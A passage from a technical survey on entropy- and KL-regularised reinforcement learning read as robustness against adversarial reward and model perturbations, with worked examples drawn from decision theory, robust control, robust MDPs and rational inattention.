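The rate of exchange explains the softmax probabilities. At the worst case in the example, an adversary that takes another 0.01 from the better action's reward must add about 0.027 to the other's. The softmax policy chooses the better action 2.718 times as often, so the adversary gains nothing from this trade. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this geometrically. On a plot of the allowed rewards for two actions, the slope of the boundary at the worst case gives the ratio of the policy's action probabilities.

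The adversary also cannot lower the reward of any single action a by more than τ log(1/π0(a)), and it gets close to this limit only by greatly raising the rewards of the other actions. The limit is low for actions that the reference policy favours and high for those it rarely takes. Suppose there are two actions and the reference policy takes the better one 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the adversary could lower the reward of the better action by up to 2.303, but that of the other by no more than 0.105. The regularised policy takes the better action 23.2% of the time, and the worst case lowers that action's reward by 0.841 and raises the other's by 0.159. If the reference policy never takes an action, the adversary can lower that action's reward without limit, which matches the infinite KL penalty for using it.

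The set of allowed perturbations grows with the temperature. As τ goes to zero, any fixed decrease makes an exponential blow up, so only increases remain. An adversary that can only raise rewards poses no threat, and the agent takes the best action every time. As τ goes to infinity, the inequality approaches Σ π0(a) Δ(a) ≤ 0. The adversary can then move any amount of reward between actions as long as the average under the reference policy does not fall, and the only safe policy is the reference policy itself. With the uniform reference, the example gives:

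| τ | Probability of better action | Taken from better action | Added to other action | Ceiling on any decrease | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 1.931 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.693 | 1.620 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 6.931 | 1.512 |

At τ = 10 the adversary could reduce the better action's reward by nearly 7, but against the optimal policy it reduces it by less than 0.5. It only needs to close a gap of 1 between the two actions' rewards, and going further would do less harm to an agent that takes both actions about equally often. The size of the worst-case perturbation is therefore a poor measure of how much change the policy can withstand.

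### From a price to a limit

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this adversary for a single decision. Ortega and Lee wanted to know how planning by agents with too few resources to find the best action relates to decisions in hostile environments. Such an agent starts from a prior policy, and the KL term measures the resources the agent uses to move away from that policy.

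Their adversary faces a penalty instead of a limit. It can lower the reward of each action a by any amount Δ(a), but the penalty, Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ), grows exponentially with those reductions. They prove that maximising the KL-regularised objective gives the same policy as playing against this adversary. They also prove the indifference result, and point out that it is a familiar property of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy. If one action were still strictly better after the adversary's move, the agent would always take it, and the adversary would then do better by shifting its reductions onto that action.

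The costs in their game are τ log(π(a)/π0(a)) + τ log τ. The τ log τ term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the policy, and it is zero at τ = 1. At other temperatures, it prevents the costs from being read as amounts of lost reward. At τ = 10 the term is 23.0, so in the example the adversary would subtract 23.5 from the reward of the better action and 22.5 from that of the other, while incurring a penalty of 10.

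Changing the penalty to τ Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) − τ removes the extra term and makes the value of the game equal to the KL-regularised objective. The adversary's best perturbation then has a penalty of zero for every policy. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a constraint that allows every perturbation for which this expression is at most zero.

That step turns a game against an imaginary opponent into a guarantee over a specific set of rewards, called the robust set. If the true reward is in this set, a policy earns at least its regularised value without further training. Whether a particular changed reward is in the set can be checked. Ortega and Lee's game gives the same policy but doesn't specify which changes the guarantee covers.

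### Several steps

In a Markov decision process, the adversary perturbs the reward of every action in every state, and the inequality must hold in each state separately. Adding up the single-state equalities over the states that the agent visits gives the same result for discounted totals. The worst-case perturbation is still τ log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)). For the optimal policy, the soft Bellman recursion makes this equal to

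Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This difference is the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the state's overall value. The adversary thus cancels each action's advantage and makes the actions' long-run values equal, which may require very unequal immediate rewards.

Suppose an agent stands at a door. It can leave, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or it can enter a room, which pays nothing. In the room it chooses between the two actions from the earlier example, worth 2 and 1, and then the episode ends. With τ = 1, no discounting and a uniform reference policy, the recursion gives:

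| Place | Action | Nominal reward | Q | Probability | Δ | Perturbed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Leave | 1 | 1.000 | 0.350 | −0.357 | 1.357 |
| Door | Enter | 0 | 1.620 | 0.650 | 0.263 | −0.263 |
| Room | Better action | 2 | 2.000 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 1.620 |
| Room | Other action | 1 | 1.000 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 1.620 |

Under the perturbed rewards, leaving gives an immediate reward of 1.357. Entering gives −0.263 and then 1.620 in the room, for the same total.

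Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrated the result in a small grid world. The agent gets 5 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for stepping into water, and otherwise gets nothing. They trained it with a discount factor of 0.99 at three temperatures and computed the worst-case reward perturbation for each state and action. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. At the lowest temperature, the adversary is weak and the agent behaves almost deterministically.

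They then found that r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − Δ(s, a) was the same for all four moves in each square. This confirms that training had found the optimal regularised policy, since the equality fails for suboptimal policies. Other researchers had already used the same equation, under the name path consistency, as a training target for policies and values. The grid world illustrates the adversary well, but the perturbations were calculated from the formula, so it does not show how the agents would perform if someone changed the rewards for other reasons.

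The inequality applies to each state separately, so the adversary cannot lower the reward of every action in a state at once, or offset a decrease in one state with an increase in another. If the nominal reward is too high for every action in some state, the true reward lies outside the robust set.

### Optimal for the worst-case reward

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to any concave objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Their results cover KL penalties on policies, several imitation learning methods, and exploration without any reward. In their formulation, the adversary moves first and picks a new reward r′ to minimise the sum of the best achievable return and a penalty for departing from the nominal reward. They prove that this minimum equals the best value of the regularised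 objective.

They then prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward, and their abstract presents this as the main finding. They find it striking because the agent maximises something other than expected reward, yet its policy is optimal for some ordinary reward function. The statement is true, but it has very little content for a KL penalty.

The form of the worst-case reward shows why. Under a condition that KL penalties satisfy, Husain and colleagues show that it is

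r*(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The discounted sum of this reward telescopes, much as the forecaster's log loss did in the maximum causal entropy model, and only the value of the starting state survives:

E[Σ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] = E[V(s₀)]

The right side does not depend on the policy, so every policy earns the same total under the worst-case reward. Every policy is therefore optimal for that reward, including the worst policy under the nominal reward. Husain and colleagues do this calculation while proving the formula for r*, but they do not draw this conclusion.

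The example with the door shows what does set the regularised policy apart:

| Policy | Under nominal reward | Under worst-case reward r* | Guaranteed over the robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 1.475 | 1.357 | 1.357 |
| Enter, then take the better action | 2.000 | 1.357 | 0.614 |
| Even mixture at each choice | 1.250 | 1.357 | 1.250 |
| Leave at once | 1.000 | 1.357 | 0.307 |

All four policies are optimal for r*, but they differ greatly in how far their reward can fall. The regularised policy has the highest worst-case reward, and this minimax guarantee is the main result of the duality. Likewise, every guess about the fair coin was a Bayes act, but only the even mixture was robust. Someone who knew that the true reward was r* would have no reason to prefer the regularised policy, but it limits the loss for someone who knows only that the true reward is in the set.

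### Training on an altered reward

Husain and colleagues also ran two experiments with soft actor-critic, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. They trained agents on an altered reward that made poor outcomes look better than they were, then tested them on the true reward. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pole upright and hold it there, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less.

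In both environments, agents trained with a moderate entropy weight did better on the true reward than agents trained without entropy. Performance declined when the weight was too high, at 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah. This decline is compatible with the theory, because a higher weight protects against larger changes in the reward but lowers the nominal reward.

However, the improvement is not evidence for the minimax guarantee. In Pendulum the reward depends almost entirely on the pole's angle and speed, and hardly at all on the current action, so going from the altered reward back to the true one lowers the reward of every action in an affected state by about 5. The inequality doesn't allow such a change. The agents coped with it anyway, perhaps because entropy helped them to explore during training.

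### Other penalties

The KL divergence belongs to a family called α-divergences, and Brekelmans and colleagues derive the adversary for the whole family. For α other than 0 and 1, the divergence is

D(π) = [1 − Σ π0(a)^(1−α) π(a)^α] / (α(1 − α))

The α-divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π0 tends to KL(π‖π0) as α approaches 1. With a uniform reference policy, it equals a negative multiple of the Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy, plus a constant. Regularising with it at α = 2 gives the sparsemax policies that Lee and colleagues derived from the Brier score.

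Changing the divergence alters the shape of the robust set. At α = 2, as long as the perturbations are not too uneven, the adversary may choose any Δ for which

(average of Δ under π0) + (variance of Δ under π0)/(2τ) ≤ 0

In the two-action example with τ = 1, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.75. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.375 and raises the other's by 0.625, so both are worth 1.625. These figures are very close to those for the KL penalty.

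The two penalties differ at low temperatures, where sparsemax gives some actions zero probability. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, α = 2 and τ = 0.1, in which the agent always takes the first action. The worst-case formula lowers that action's reward by 0.05 and raises the other's by 0.15, giving perturbed rewards of 1.05 and 0.95. These are unequal because indifference applies only to actions that the policy uses. The adversary could raise the unused action's reward by a further 0.1 without affecting what the agent earns, so there is still a worst-case reward under which all policies tie. The example also shows that a robust policy need not be random, since this deterministic agent has a guaranteed reward of 1.05 over its robust set.

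Penalising visits instead of actions allows the adversary a wider range of reward changes. Husain and colleagues consider a penalty on the sum of squared visit probabilities, for which the adversary's penalty is a quarter of the sum of squared changes to the reward. From this they derive a link between regularised policies and the squared-error loss that deep Q-learning uses to fit its value estimates. But the squared penalty applies when the adversary raises rewards as well as when it lowers them, and their equality requires a penalty that never increases when rewards do. They note that only an inequality holds otherwise, so the link to Q-learning is looser than they suggest.

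*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* applies the duality between entropy and log-sum-exp to state entropy. The resulting worst-case perturbation, averaged over the policy's actions, lowers rewards most in the states the agent visits most often. This adversary can shift reward from one state to another, which a penalty on action probabilities alone does not allow. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes such adversaries as responding to global patterns of behaviour, and extends the same duality to an objective that includes reward shaping. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which deals with learned rewards, describes its form of reward uncertainty as outside the existing analysis of regularisation as robustness.

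## Stating the model uncertainty first and deriving the policy from it

Economists, control engineers and operations researchers usually start from the uncertainty instead of a regulariser. They state what the decision maker doesn't know, choose a criterion, and derive the policy. Sometimes that policy is randomised, but its probabilities need not follow the softmax rule.

### Sets of probabilities

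Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the robust Bayes criterion from axioms about preferences. Their decision maker ranks acts, which assign a result to each state of the world. A result may itself be a lottery with known odds. They proved that anyone whose rankings obey the axioms behaves as if she had a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of distributions, and valued an act f at

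min over q in C of E_q[u(f)]

The two most important axioms are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty independence means that mixing two acts with the same sure result in the same proportion never reverses the preference between them. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two acts likes letting a coin choose between them at least as much as taking either one.

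Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the decision maker thinks the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 on red is worth 3 to her, and so is the same bet on black. If a fair coin picks the colour, her expected payoff is 5 whatever the urn contains.

### A price for distorting the odds

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, considered a decision maker who has a single model but suspects that it is slightly wrong. Nature may replace the model's distribution p with any other distribution q, but pays a penalty of θ KL(q‖p). This rule is called multiplier preferences. Here θ is a price, unrelated to the feature weights in the forecasting problem, and a low θ means little trust in the model. The value of an act is

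min over q of {E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p)} = −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)]

The proof is the same as for the softmax policy, but with the signs changed. Nature's best choice is proportional to p(x) exp(−u(x)/θ), which shifts probability towards bad outcomes.

Take a bet that pays 10 or 0 at even odds, with a sure 4 as the alternative:

| θ | Nature's chance of a win | Expected payoff | Nature's penalty | Value of the bet | Choice |
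|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.119 | 1.192 | 1.639 | 2.831 | Sure 4 |
| 20 | 0.378 | 3.775 | 0.606 | 4.381 | Bet |

The name "multiplier" comes from reading θ as the Lagrange multiplier on a limit, KL(q‖p) ≤ η. However, a penalty and a limit can lead to different choices. At θ = 20, the minimising distribution has a divergence of 0.030 from p. An agent that guards against every distribution within that divergence values the bet at 3.775 and refuses it. The multiplier agent accepts the bet because the penalty adds 0.606 to that value.

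### What the axioms rule out

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, placed both rules in one family:

min over q of {E_q[u(f)] + c(q)}

Variational preferences rank an act by the minimum, over distributions q, of its expected utility under q plus a penalty c(q). If c is zero inside a set C of distributions and infinite outside it, they reduce to maxmin expected utility. If c(q) = θ KL(q‖p), where p is the reference distribution, they reduce to multiplier preferences. The family requires only a weaker form of certainty independence than maxmin expected utility does. When two acts are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure result, replacing that result with another cannot reverse the preference between the mixtures, but changing the proportion can.

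Shrinking the stakes can change a multiplier agent's choice but not a maxmin agent's. At θ = 5, the multiplier agent prefers a sure 4 to a bet that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability under her reference model. If all the stakes shrink to a tenth, she values the bet at 0.475 and prefers it to a sure 0.4. A maxmin agent who puts the chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.7 values the two bets at 3 and 0.3, so she chooses the sure amount both times.

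*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) identified Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle as the key additional axiom that singles out the KL penalty within the family. Under this principle, if two acts give the same result in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that result is. Multiplier preferences satisfy it because E_p[exp(−u/θ)] is a sum over states, so the shared terms cancel.

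Maxmin agents can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A cautious maxmin agent would rather bet on red than on black, since there might be no black balls. But she would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", although adding yellow changes both bets in the same way. Many people choose this way, a pattern Daniel Ellsberg made famous. A multiplier agent with one reference distribution over the three colours cannot have both preferences.

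The sure-thing principle also makes distrust of a model hard to detect. If every bet depends on events without known odds, a multiplier agent chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with the more risk-averse utility −exp(−u/θ). Strzalecki showed that lotteries with known odds distinguish distrust of the model from risk aversion. With θ = 5, our agent values the bet at 5 and takes it if she knows the coin is fair, but values it at 2.83 and refuses it if even odds are only her best guess.

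### Risk-sensitive control

Engineers had used the same exponential criterion for decades under the name of risk-sensitive control. When θ is large, the value is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ, so an agent who fears errors in her model behaves like one who dislikes variance. The bet has a variance of 25, so at θ = 20 the approximation gives 4.375, while the exact value is 4.381.

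When losses are unbounded, too much caution can make the value minus infinity. Suppose the agent loses x², where x has a standard normal distribution under her model. At θ = 4 the value is −1.386, compared with −1 if she trusts the model. At θ = 2 or below it is minus infinity, because nature can increase the variance of x without limit, and the added loss outgrows the penalty for departing from the model.

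For a sequence of choices without discounting, the recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − θ log E[exp(−V(s′)/θ)]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

The soft Bellman recursion takes an exponential average over the agent's actions and an ordinary expectation over next states. The recursion here instead takes the exponential average over next states, with a minus sign, and the agent chooses the best action. At θ = 1, this recursion gives a 1% chance of 10 a value of about 0.01. The older forecasting method that Ziebart and colleagues criticised uses a plus sign and gives about 5.4.

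### The same bet under an entropy bonus

An entropy-regularised agent with τ = 1, choosing between the bet and the sure 4, takes the bet with probability 0.731 because its expected reward is 5, one more than the alternative. The probability would be the same if the bet paid exactly 5 every time, or if it paid 1,000 or −990 at even odds. The multiplier agent with θ = 20 values that last bet at −976.

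Entropy regularisation uses a KL term to penalise the agent for moving its action probabilities away from the reference policy, whereas multiplier preferences use one to penalise nature for moving the outcome probabilities away from the model. Spread in the payoffs therefore raises the value above the reference mean in the first case and lowers it below the mean in the second. If an agent can choose between actions worth 10 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 5, the KL-regularised value is 7.17. If nature chooses between outcomes worth 10 and 0, with even reference odds and θ = 5, the value is 2.83.

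The reward adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues derived does not close this gap. It can lower the reward for taking the bet, but the reduction depends on how likely the agent is to take the bet, not on how widely the payoffs vary.

A multiplier agent may also randomise if nature has to choose the odds before she tosses her coin. She would then take the bet with probability 0.203 at θ = 5 and 0.811 at θ = 20. In both cases nature lowers the chance of winning to exactly 0.4, so the bet and the sure 4 have the same expected payoff. She is again indifferent between the two, but here her probability of taking the bet depends on the spread of its payoffs. If the bet always paid 5, she would always take it.

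### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer applies the maxmin criterion to dynamics by specifying a robust set of them and looking for the policy with the highest worst-case discounted reward over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes building the set from data, for example by putting confidence intervals around the observed transition frequencies. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its worst-case value or more, a guarantee that tuning a temperature for performance does not provide.

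Without further restrictions, these problems can be very hard. One difficulty arises when the same unknown affects several states. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an unknown number p between 0 and 1 determines the rewards in two states, A and B. At A, the agent's best action earns 1 − p. At B, it can play safe for 0 or gamble for 2p − 1. An agent that starts at B should play safe, since p might be 0. But if a fair coin decides where it starts, gambling half the time at B guarantees 0.25 on average, because a low p reduces the reward from gambling but increases the reward at A.

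The best policy at B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start at A, so no recursion that handles each state separately can find it. Grand-Clément shows that, in general, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of finding a closed route that visits every point of a network once.

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming rectangularity, which means that the adversary's options in one state do not depend on its choices elsewhere. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses the dynamics of each state separately. Under sa-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each action in each state. If an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, a robust version of the Bellman recursion holds:

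V(s) = max over π of min over P of Σ π(a) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

A single policy that ignores the past is then best from every starting state, and it forms a saddle point with the worst-case dynamics. However, the assumption can weaken the guarantee. In the example with A and B, a rectangular adversary could set p to 1 at A and 0 at B, which would lower the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.

Convexity of the robust set matters here, as it did in forecasting. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to choose again. The agent does not know which action is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37. An agent that chooses its first action by coin toss and then sticks to whichever action the outcome shows to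 be good guarantees 4.29. If the robust set also includes mixtures of the two possibilities, nature can make both actions reach the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

Whether the robust policy is random depends on how the unknown probabilities are related. Suppose going left reaches a good state with probability p, going right reaches it with probability 1 − p, and p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An even mixture reaches the good state half the time for every p, while either action alone could reach it only 20% of the time. If the two probabilities can vary independently over the same range, both are 0.2 in the worst case and mixing gains nothing. This independence across state-action pairs is called sa-rectangularity, and under it some deterministic policy is always optimal.

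Even when the agent has to randomise, it rarely needs every action. Grand-Clément proves that with a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set, the agent needs to mix at most k + 1 actions in a state whose dynamics can vary in k dimensions. With one unknown per state, two actions are enough even if a hundred are available, whereas a softmax policy with a uniform reference would use all hundred.

Grand-Clément presents proofs of 2026 results showing that rectangularity is nearly unavoidable. A policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the robust set, once mixtures are added, is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set with its mixtures must be sa-rectangular. These theorems allow rewards to depend on the next state, but some non-rectangular sets remain manageable when rewards do not.

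Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain dynamics because, for a fixed policy, the return is linear in the rewards. Each reward is weighted by how often the agent visits that state and takes that action, and changing the dynamics changes these weights.

Entropy does appear in this literature, but it serves to make the computation easier, since the robust set already describes the uncertainty. One of Grand-Clément's exercises, which follows a method published in 2025, subtracts τ times the KL divergence from the uniform policy inside the robust recursion. With n actions, this lowers the value by at most τ log n/(1 − γ), and a change of variables then makes the problem convex.

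### Building a regulariser from a chosen set

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, set out to use regularisation as a cheap way to solve robust problems. They start with a set of possible changes to the nominal rewards. If the adversary adds ρ(a) to the reward of each action, its best choice lowers the expected reward by

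Ω(π) = max over ρ of [−Σ π(a) ρ(a)]

The robust problem is therefore a regularised problem with Ω as the penalty. If the changes form a ball of radius α, so that Σ ρ(a)² ≤ α², the penalty is α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(Σ π(a)²). Since ‖π‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√n for a uniform policy over n actions, the penalty favours randomness.

With the earlier action rewards of 2 and 1, the agent always takes the better action for any radius α up to 1. At α = 2, it takes that action with probability 0.689. The worst case then subtracts 1.823 from the better action's reward and 0.823 from the other's, leaving both at 0.177. This adversary can lower every reward at once, unlike the one implied by the KL penalty. Derman and colleagues can also recover Shannon entropy this way, but only with reward sets that change with the policy, so the set cannot be specified before the policy is chosen.

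Uncertain dynamics need a different kind of penalty. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the adversary can move 0.1 of probability from one to the other. The agent loses 1, before discounting. If the states are worth 10 and 9, it loses only 0.1, and if they are worth the same, it loses nothing. The harm from changed dynamics depends on the values of the states that follow, so the penalty has to depend on the value function V as well as the policy. With a ball of radius α_r for rewards and one of radius α_P for dynamics, the full penalty is

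‖π‖ (α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖)

Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularised Markov decision process. They conclude that a penalty on the policy alone accounts for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain dynamics.

Because V now appears inside its own penalty, their convergence proof requires α_P to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the limit is about 0.001, so the method covers only small changes in dynamics. It can also be too conservative, because the ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer sum to one. For example, if a process has two states that both have value 10, no valid change in dynamics can affect the expected value of the next state, but with γ = 0.9 and α_P = 0.1 the formula still gives a deterministic policy a penalty of 1.27. Kumar and colleagues (2022) later restricted the set to valid probabilities,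 which makes the policies less conservative but takes more computation.

In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) found that standard robust planning took 118.6 seconds on a grid with 25 squares, while twice regularised planning took 0.03 seconds.

They also trained agents on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and then changed physical properties such as gravity. The twice regularised agents did about as well as conventional robust ones, and both usually did better than ordinary agents. Changing the pole's mass, however, affected all three alike.

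These tests provide little evidence about random policies. The learning algorithms use sa-rectangular sets, for which a deterministic policy is optimal. The experiments also used the same radii everywhere, so each update subtracts the same amount, α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖, whatever the state and action. Subtracting a constant at each step cannot change which policy is best in a process that never ends, and in one that ends it changes only the incentive to finish sooner or later. The better results under altered physics may therefore come more from that incentive, or from the training process, than from hedging between possible dynamics.

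### Letting nature choose the prior

A Bayesian agent can learn which environment it is in, but it needs a prior. In minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning, nature picks the worst prior for the agent over whole decision processes, and the agent picks a policy that can adapt to what it observes. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, connected this game to Grünwald and Dawid's generalised entropy. They proposed limiting nature to priors that match an observed statistic, but found no useful way to compute the policies for larger problems.

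In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) evaluate policies by regret, the difference between what the agent earns and what it could have earned if it had known the environment. They don't use reward because if nature picks the environment to minimise the agent's reward, it may pick one where every reward is zero, and then all policies are equally good.

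The policy depends on the choice between reward and regret as well as on the model uncertainty, and that choice can reverse a recommendation. Suppose an agent acts once, in one of two possible worlds. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. To maximise its worst-case expected reward, the agent should choose A with probability 0.75, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.75 in both worlds. To minimise its worst-case expected regret, it should choose A with probability 0.25. Adding a third world in which both actions give 0 would reduce every policy's worst-case expected reward to zero, so the first criterion could no longer distinguish between policies, but the second would still recommend the same policy.

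For a finite set of environments and a fixed number of steps, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the regret game has a value, so the order of play doesn't matter. This result fails if the agent's rival knows only the prior and not the environment, because an agent that also knows the prior can match the rival and have zero regret, while an agent that must commit first generally cannot. They also warn that, as with the fair coin, a best response to the worst prior need not be a minimax policy, which may have to mix several best responses.

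In a simple learning problem with two slot machines whose winning probabilities are unknown, the computed worst-case prior for each machine was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) when the discount factor γ was 0.9. This prior puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, which has the most entropy but is not the worst case. The worst-case prior becomes more concentrated with more machines or a higher discount factor, so no single prior is worst for every task.

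In five sets of 16 small random environments, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This was expected, since the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret. A more informative experiment used environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, where the researchers could find only an approximate solution. They tested the policies on six priors, including one concentrated on a standard benchmark that they had not used to choose the policy. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust over the six priors taken together, although the theory does not guarantee this for approximate solutions.

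## Explanations of the entropy term that need no adversary

An agent can follow the softmax policy without guarding against anything. Suppose it chooses many times between actions worth 2 and 1, and takes the better one 73.1% of the time. The agent may have little time to think, misjudge what the actions are worth, be searching for an unknown goal, or still be in training. Each explanation gives τ a different meaning, and so predicts different behaviour when circumstances change.

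### The price of processing information

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) let f(p) be the effort of narrowing a set of possibilities to a part with probability p. They assume that narrowing to a less probable part takes more effort, and that narrowing in two stages takes the same total effort as doing it all at once, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only a logarithm satisfies both conditions, so f(p) = −τ log p. They compare this to squeezing a one-molecule gas into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature, which takes work proportional to −log p.

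Suppose an agent starts from a habit π0 and adopts a policy π. Action a then carries a penalty of τ log(π(a)/π0(a)), which averages to τ KL(π‖π0) under π. The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus this average penalty, where τ is the reward deducted per nat of information.

An agent that computed the best trade-off would face a harder problem than finding the best action. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent need not compute it. In their account, the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and the formula is an outside observer's description of the result. If the agent draws m options from a continuous distribution and keeps the best, its choice has exactly the softmax form, with 1/τ = m − 1 and a reward equal to the logarithm of the option's percentile.

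That reward depends only on rank, which limits the analogy. With two equally likely actions, the best of two draws is the better action 75% of the time, whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 2 and 1.9. Softmax at τ = 1 picks the better action 73.1% of the time in the first case and 52.5% in the second. Ortega and Braun also prove that, for a finite set of options, the gap between the two rules shrinks exponentially as the number of draws increases. But with many draws both rules almost always pick the best option, so the theorem has little bearing on an agent that can make only a few.

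The effect of higher stakes depends on whether the agent faces a fixed penalty per nat of information it processes or a limit on nats per choice. With the penalty fixed at τ = 1, raising the rewards to 20 and 10 makes the agent take the better action more than 99.99% of the time. The original policy uses 0.111 nats per choice. If the agent can process no more than that, it takes the better action 73.1% of the time whatever the stakes, and the implied τ rises to 10 for the new rewards. More time to think should lower τ in either case.

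### Paying to find out what the actions are worth

In the model of Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent does not know the rewards but can pay to learn about them. It may ask any questions it likes, at a cost of τ for each nat by which the answers reduce its uncertainty on average. Their agent never pays to distinguish between two situations in which it would act the same way. The information it buys therefore equals the information that its action carries about the rewards:

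E[KL(P(·|v)‖P0)]

Here v is the list of true rewards, P(a|v) is the probability of choosing a when the rewards are v, and P0 is the average of P(a|v) over the agent's prior beliefs. For a given P0, the agent solves the KL-regularised problem for each v, with P0 as the reference policy. The solution is the same as before, except that the agent also chooses P0. If all the actions are alike under the agent's prior beliefs, P0 is uniform and the agent's choices follow the ordinary softmax rule.

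Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 2 and the other 1, but thinks each equally likely to be the better one. At τ = 1 it acquires 0.111 nats of information and picks the better action 73.1% of the time. It always takes the action that looks better, and its errors come from imperfect information, not from randomising its choice.

Better prior information can remove the randomness. An agent that starts out 60% sure that A is the better action picks A 87.3% of the time when A is better, but picks B only 51.8% of the time when B is better. Once it is at least 73.1% sure, it acquires no information and always takes A. By contrast, an agent with an entropy bonus still randomises when it knows both rewards exactly.

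The model also differs from softmax when the set of options changes. If someone adds an exact copy of the worse action, a softmax policy with a uniform reference takes the better action only 57.6% of the time. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive agent ignores an option it knows is a duplicate.

Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose two states are equally likely and τ = 1. Action A yields 1 in both states, while B yields 0 in the first and 1.4 in the second. The agent always takes A, because the penalty for learning the state would exceed the gain. If we add an action C that yields 10 in the first state and −10 in the second, the agent learns the state almost perfectly, and takes C in the first state and B in the second.

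### Noisy evaluations

Economists more often derive the softmax rule from random utility. The agent takes the action with the highest r(a) + τg(a), where the noise terms g(a) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, P(g ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ).

A change of variables gives the choice probabilities. If g is a standard Gumbel variable, e⁻ᵍ is exponentially distributed with rate 1. For each action a, exp(−r(a)/τ) e⁻ᵍ is then exponentially distributed with rate exp(r(a)/τ), and the action with the highest noisy reward is the one for which this quantity is smallest. The probability that a given one of several independent exponential variables is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which here is the softmax probability. For rewards of 2 and 1 with τ = 1, the probability of choosing the action with the higher reward is again 0.731.

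Here τ measures the spread of the noise, whose standard deviation is 1.28τ. The exact softmax form depends on the noise being Gumbel. Normal noise with the same standard deviation would give 0.709. Matějka and McKay point out that there is no clear economic or psychological reason to expect Gumbel noise.

The noise might be error, or it might be real variation in the actions' values that the observer can't see. If it is error, the agent earns 1.731 on average. If it is real and averages zero, the agent always takes the truly better action and earns 2.313 on average, the value of the entropy-regularised objective. In that case, the entropy bonus of 0.582 is the average noise in the chosen action's value.

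Under random utility, raising all the rewards makes choices more consistent if the noise stays the same, and more time to decide helps only if it reduces the noise. Adding an option can never make an existing one more likely, so the example with action C would rule out random utility.

### Inferring actions from success

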